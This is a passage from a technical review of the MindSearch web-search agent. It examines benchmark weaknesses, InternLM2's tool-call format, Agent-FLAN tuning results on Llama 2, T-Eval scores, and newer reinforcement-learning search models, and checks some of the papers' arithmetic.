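Song (2026) reports in *Demystifying Deep Search* that many multi-hop questions, the kind Chen and colleagues used, give away the route to the answer. Some spell out the steps, and others list so many distinctive details that one search finds the target. The Eiffel Tower question in the previous section has the first flaw, because it specifies which two people to look up. Song's benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions without such hints. It also hides parts of Wikipedia so that an agent can reach each new article only through evidence it has already found. The test exposed weaknesses in 25 models. High scores on HotpotQA are therefore weak evidence that a system can decide for itself what to search for next.

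Live web search also makes the two systems hard to compare. Chen (2026), who did not work on MindSearch, argues in the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark paper that agents can't be compared fairly through commercial search services, whose workings are hidden. In Chen's experiments, a better retrieval system raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches agents needed. MindSearch and Perplexity differ in their search engines, language models and planning. Even if the judges' preference was sound, we can't tell which of these differences produced it.

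Newer benchmarks are also more demanding. *Web$hell* (2026) uses two of them for web search. WideSearch has 200 queries that each require an agent to find every item that meets certain conditions and fill in a table of their attributes. The hard part of SealQA has 254 questions for which the search results are conflicting, misleading or incomplete. Chen and colleagues did not test either kind of task, and none of their experiments included hostile pages with planted falsehoods or hidden instructions.

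MindSearch rarely appears in these newer comparisons. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for long search tasks, tested ChatGPT Search and Perplexity Pro Search. It found only one open-source system that gave reasonable results, and it was not MindSearch. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes another search system with several agents and compares it with ReAct and newer systems, but not with MindSearch. Its limits are eight searchers at once, 20 searches per searcher and half an hour per task. MindSearch's tasks were smaller, averaging about three queries and two minutes.

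Many researchers now hold the search procedure constant and compare models. *FinFIRST* (2026), a set of 123 finance questions, tested 15 model configurations, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same ReAct-style loop with web search, page visits and Python. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are still used to test small models, but the scoring differs, so the results are not comparable with MindSearch's. In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), IRCoT and Search-o1, which arrange the searches of the model Qwen3-4B without training it, averaged roughly 0.3 over seven question sets. Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model to search, reached about 0.46, so training made more difference than the arrangement of the searches for a model of that size.

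## How much depends on InternLM's training in tool use?

MindSearch works without an InternLM model, and it scored higher with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 than with InternLM2.5-7B. But InternLM2.5-7B did best among the small models tested. InternLM had trained its earlier models to write tool calls in the format that MindSearch uses. That training probably helped, but no published experiment measures how much.

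### The tool-call format

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. In ChatML, a common format for this, the usual roles are the system (which gives standing instructions), the user and the assistant. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified version with a fourth role, "environment", for the results of tool calls. Without it, a program has to present a search result as a message from another role. In the report's math prompts, for example, the interpreter's output appears as a message from the system.

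InternLM also added special tokens, which are units of text reserved for one purpose. One opens an action and another closes it. A third, right after the opening token, identifies the kind of tool. There is one such token for the code interpreter and one for plugins, meaning all other tools.

In the report's example, the system message describes a weather tool and its parameters in JSON, and a user asks about the weather in Shanghai. The model first writes an ordinary sentence saying it will look this up. It then writes the opening token, the plugin token, a line of JSON with the tool's name and the location "Shanghai", and the closing token. The program runs the tool and adds an "environment" message with a temperature of 22. The model then answers the user that it is 22 degrees.

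The opening token in this format serves only to mark a tool call, so a program can recognize a call more reliably than by looking for a word like "FinalAnswer". If the token is missing, the program can treat the text as a normal reply, so the same format works for both conversation and tool use.

The prompts that Chen and colleagues published with MindSearch contain the same tokens. WebPlanner has to put its Python code between the opening and closing tokens, with the interpreter token in front. WebSearcher has to write its searches as JSON after the plugin token. An InternLM model has seen these tokens many times in training, whereas GPT-4o has to copy them from the instructions as unusual strings of characters. A strong model can do this easily, but a small one may sometimes miscopy them, and then the program can't run the search.

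The training covered more than the format. Cai and colleagues trained InternLM2 to solve math problems by alternating between reasoning and Python code, and repeatedly collected examples that were still hard for the model. They also trained it on long texts made from books and from code repositories that use common data-analysis libraries, and found that the long code also improved its programming. Both skills matter for MindSearch because its planner writes Python and its searchers read long web pages.

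In the MindSearch experiments, Chen and colleagues measured CodeAct's lead over ReAct only with InternLM2.5-7B. Part of that lead may come from InternLM's training with the interpreter, so another model might gain less from writing code.

### Agent-FLAN

Cai and colleagues refer to a method called Agent-FLAN for the training data behind InternLM2's tool use. Agent-FLAN is a method for agent tuning, the further training of a language model on examples of planning and tool use. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, tested it on Llama 2, an older family of open models from Meta. Everyone who wrote the MindSearch paper also worked on the Agent-FLAN paper.

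Most existing training examples followed the ReAct pattern, with a thought, the name of a tool and its inputs in JSON. A model learned this fixed structure very quickly, but was slower to learn when to call a tool and what to put in the call. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text, fell to about 0.04 on the formatted parts but stayed at about 0.54 on the content.

Agent-FLAN turns these examples into ordinary conversations. In one original example, the model has to write a single block containing a thought about finding papers on AI, the name of a search tool for scientific papers and a JSON query. The new version spreads this over several turns, with short prompts that ask for the next piece. The model trains only on the replies, so it doesn't learn to produce the prompts. To preserve its ability to write fixed formats when asked, the team kept 10% of the data in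 ReAct form and added 2,000 examples of following format instructions.

Splitting the examples also made it possible to separate four abilities:

- reasoning, or the quality of the thought at each step
- retrieval, which here means choosing the right tool
- understanding, or filling in the tool's parameters correctly
- instruction following, or producing the requested format.

The model learned formats fastest and reasoning slowest. The team therefore gave reasoning the most weight, understanding three quarters of that weight, and retrieval a quarter. The weighted data had 18.1 million tokens, about half as many as the full set of conversations, and gave slightly better results. The HotpotQA score rose from 27.9 to 28.5, which is too small a gain to mean much by itself, but the team could evidently discard about half of the data without doing harm.

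Tuned models still used tools when they shouldn't. Some wrote "Thought:" and "Action:" in reply to ordinary questions, and some called functions that didn't exist. From the training data, they had learned to chat when no tools were available and to use tools when some were, but not to answer without an available tool they didn't need, or to say that they lacked the right one.

The team added negative examples for both situations. They took 761 requests from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use examples, and had GPT-3.5 answer them without any tools. In one, a blogger asked for a cryptocurrency's recent prices, and GPT-3.5 replied that it had no live data and suggested websites that did. In half of the examples, the team also listed tools irrelevant to the request.

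To measure the effect, they built a test called Agent-H with 1,845 samples. If H₁ is the share of ordinary replies in which the model wrongly falls into ReAct format, and H₂ is the share with other signs of an unwanted tool call, the score is

H = ½[(1 − H₁) + (1 − H₂)]

With negative examples, H₁ was 9.9% and H₂ was 11.9%, which gives a score of 89.1. Without them, the rates were 15.6% and 13.5%. The paper gives a score of 84.5 for these rates, but the formula gives about 85.5, so the improvement was probably 3.6 points, not 4.6. The test also relies on keywords such as "I will use", so it can count a harmless sentence as an error, and it doesn't check directly whether a function exists.

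### Results on Llama 2

The training tasks came from seven sources: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (online shopping), Mind2Web (using websites), ToolBench, and one set of tasks each for databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. ToolBench supplied 22,867 of the 24,703 examples. The held-out tests, which contributed no training examples, were HotpotQA, SciWorld (science experiments in a text world), WebArena (web browsing), T-Eval and Agent-H. The main comparison was with AgentTuning, an earlier method that the team reimplemented with the same amount of data.

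| Model | HotpotQA | SciWorld | WebArena | T-Eval | Agent-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 27.4 | 78.7 |
| with AgentTuning | 25.4 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 61.8 | 84.5 |
| with Agent-FLAN | 28.5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 66.0 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4 | 52.1 | 36.4 | 6.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 |

Agent-FLAN beat AgentTuning by an average of 3.5 points on the held-out tests. The team had built two of these tests, T-Eval and Agent-H, but Agent-FLAN still led by an average of 2.8 points on the other three. The two methods were close on the training tasks, where Agent-FLAN scored 2.01, AgentTuning 1.89 and GPT-4 2.75.

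Agent tuning apparently improved the model's ability to operate tools much more than its ability to find and combine facts. Its score more than doubled on T-Eval, which tests the individual steps of tool use. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, its score rose by only 5.9 points and remained far below GPT-4's. That gain may not all come from the tool examples, because the team mixed them with an equal share of ordinary conversations.

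Most of the benefit came from the first quarter of the data, and adding more helped less and less. Larger Llama 2 models did better throughout. The training had little effect on general knowledge, math or programming. The 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 50.0 to 49.7, while the 13B and 70B models improved slightly.

### T-Eval

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) scores six parts of tool use separately: instruction following, planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding and review. According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), T-Eval compares a model's planned tools with a reference list, and each next tool call with the expected one. This can show where a model goes wrong, but a model that solves the task another way may lose points. An alternative is to run the calls and check the outcome.

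InternLM2-Chat-7B scored 65.8 on T-Eval, averaged over English and Chinese, the best result among models of up to 7 billion parameters in Cai and colleagues' comparison. ChatGLM3-6B scored 63.0 and Qwen-7B-Chat 59.3. The larger InternLM2-Chat-20B scored only 64.3. On the English part, InternLM2-Chat-7B's 66.1 was almost the same as the 66.0 scored by Llama 2 7B with Agent-FLAN tuning. If the test was run the same way for both papers, tuning had brought an older and generally weaker model up to InternLM2's level. A high T-Eval score is therefore good evidence of agent tuning, but weaker evidence that a model will answer difficult questions well. The team also used T-Eval's categories to divide Agent-FLAN's training data, so it was training for the abilities its own test measures.

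### What InternLM said about InternLM2.5

All of this concerns InternLM2, but MindSearch uses InternLM2.5. InternLM wrote in the early MindSearch README that it had optimized its models for the system, but did not explain how. The MindSearch paper cites the InternLM2 report for InternLM2.5. That report came out in March 2024, before InternLM2.5, and its section on tools covers general tool calls and code but not training for web search.

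"Optimized" could mean that InternLM trained the model on recorded MindSearch sessions, or only that MindSearch's prompts use a format the model had already learned. Chen and colleagues mention in the MindSearch paper that a multi-agent system offers a simple way to construct long training tasks for a single model, but they present this as a possibility and do not report training InternLM2.5 this way. The special tokens are well documented, but special training in web search is so far only InternLM's claim.

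### MindSearch with other models

Chen and colleagues ran MindSearch on HotpotQA with several models, which gives a rough test of how much InternLM's training matters. The GPT-4o average below is calculated from its scores on the three levels.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 74 | 78 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 70 | 71 | 68 | 69.6 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 69 | 66 | 57 | 64.0 |
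| GLM-4-9B | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 59 | 52 | 57.6 |

InternLM2.5-7B beat both other small models, including one with 2 billion more parameters, as one would expect if InternLM's tuning helped. DeepSeek-V2, which is many times larger, did even better, especially on the hard questions. General ability can evidently make up for a lack of practice with InternLM's format.

The lead over the small models is less certain than it looks. If there were 300 questions, as the whole-number scores suggest, the standard error of the difference between InternLM2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B is about

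√(0.64 × 0.36 / 300 + 0.576 × 0.424 / 300) ≈ 0.040

or 4 percentage points. The lead of 6.4 points is about one and a half times that, and the lead of 4 points over GLM-4-9B is no larger than the error itself. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since all the models presumably answered the same questions, but chance could still explain much of the result.

Even if InternLM's lead were certain, tool training might not be the cause. The models learned from different data, and one may know more of the answers without searching. InternLM2.5-7B scored 37.6 on HotpotQA without searching, so MindSearch added about 26 points. The paper doesn't give Qwen2.5-7B's score without searching. If it was 31, MindSearch helped both models equally. The gap could also have come from differences in how well the models program or read long pages, or from prompts that suited InternLM's format. Chen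 and colleagues say that the other models needed "little adaptation", but they don't say what they changed.

GPT-4o had none of InternLM's tuning, yet it gained about three quarters as much as InternLM2.5-7B did from using MindSearch instead of ReAct. So at least part of the benefit of MindSearch's design doesn't depend on InternLM's training. To find out how much the training adds, someone would have to train two copies of the same base model, one with the tool-use examples and one without, and run both in MindSearch.

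### Models that learn to search

Agent-FLAN trains a model to imitate examples of good tool use. Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. This way, nobody has to write out the right searches in advance. For Search-R1, the small trained model whose results appear in the previous section, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the model has to learn from that when to search and what to search for.

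InternLM2 had already gone through reinforcement learning, but Cai and colleagues rewarded it for answers that people were likely to prefer rather than for searching successfully. The effect on tool use was mixed. The 7B model's T-Eval score barely changed, from 65.5 to 65.8, while its score on CIBench, the team's test of data analysis with Python, rose from 39.9 to 48.9.

Training a model to search also changes what the surrounding program has to do. MindSearch prescribes the steps of a search, while *SimpleDeepSearcher* (2025) has a single reasoning model decide when to search as it reasons. The model writes a query between two special markers, and the program runs the search and inserts the results between two others. The model then continues from where it stopped and can search again, up to a fixed limit. The format is close to InternLM's tool calls, but there is no separate planner or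 graph.

*SimpleDeepSearcher* still keeps some of MindSearch's division of labor. According to its prompt, the system analyzes the web pages and returns helpful information, so the model doesn't have to read every page in full. But its single chain of reasoning has to wait for each result before continuing, so it loses MindSearch's parallel searches, along with the graph that users can inspect.

These methods need suitable training questions. *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research* (Xia, 2026) describes InfoSeek, an open framework that generates such questions synthetically. Training on them improved search much more than training on traditional datasets, across several base models and training methods. Because such improvements are in the model itself, a developer can use them in a simple loop like Lagent's ReAct agent, without MindSearch's graph.
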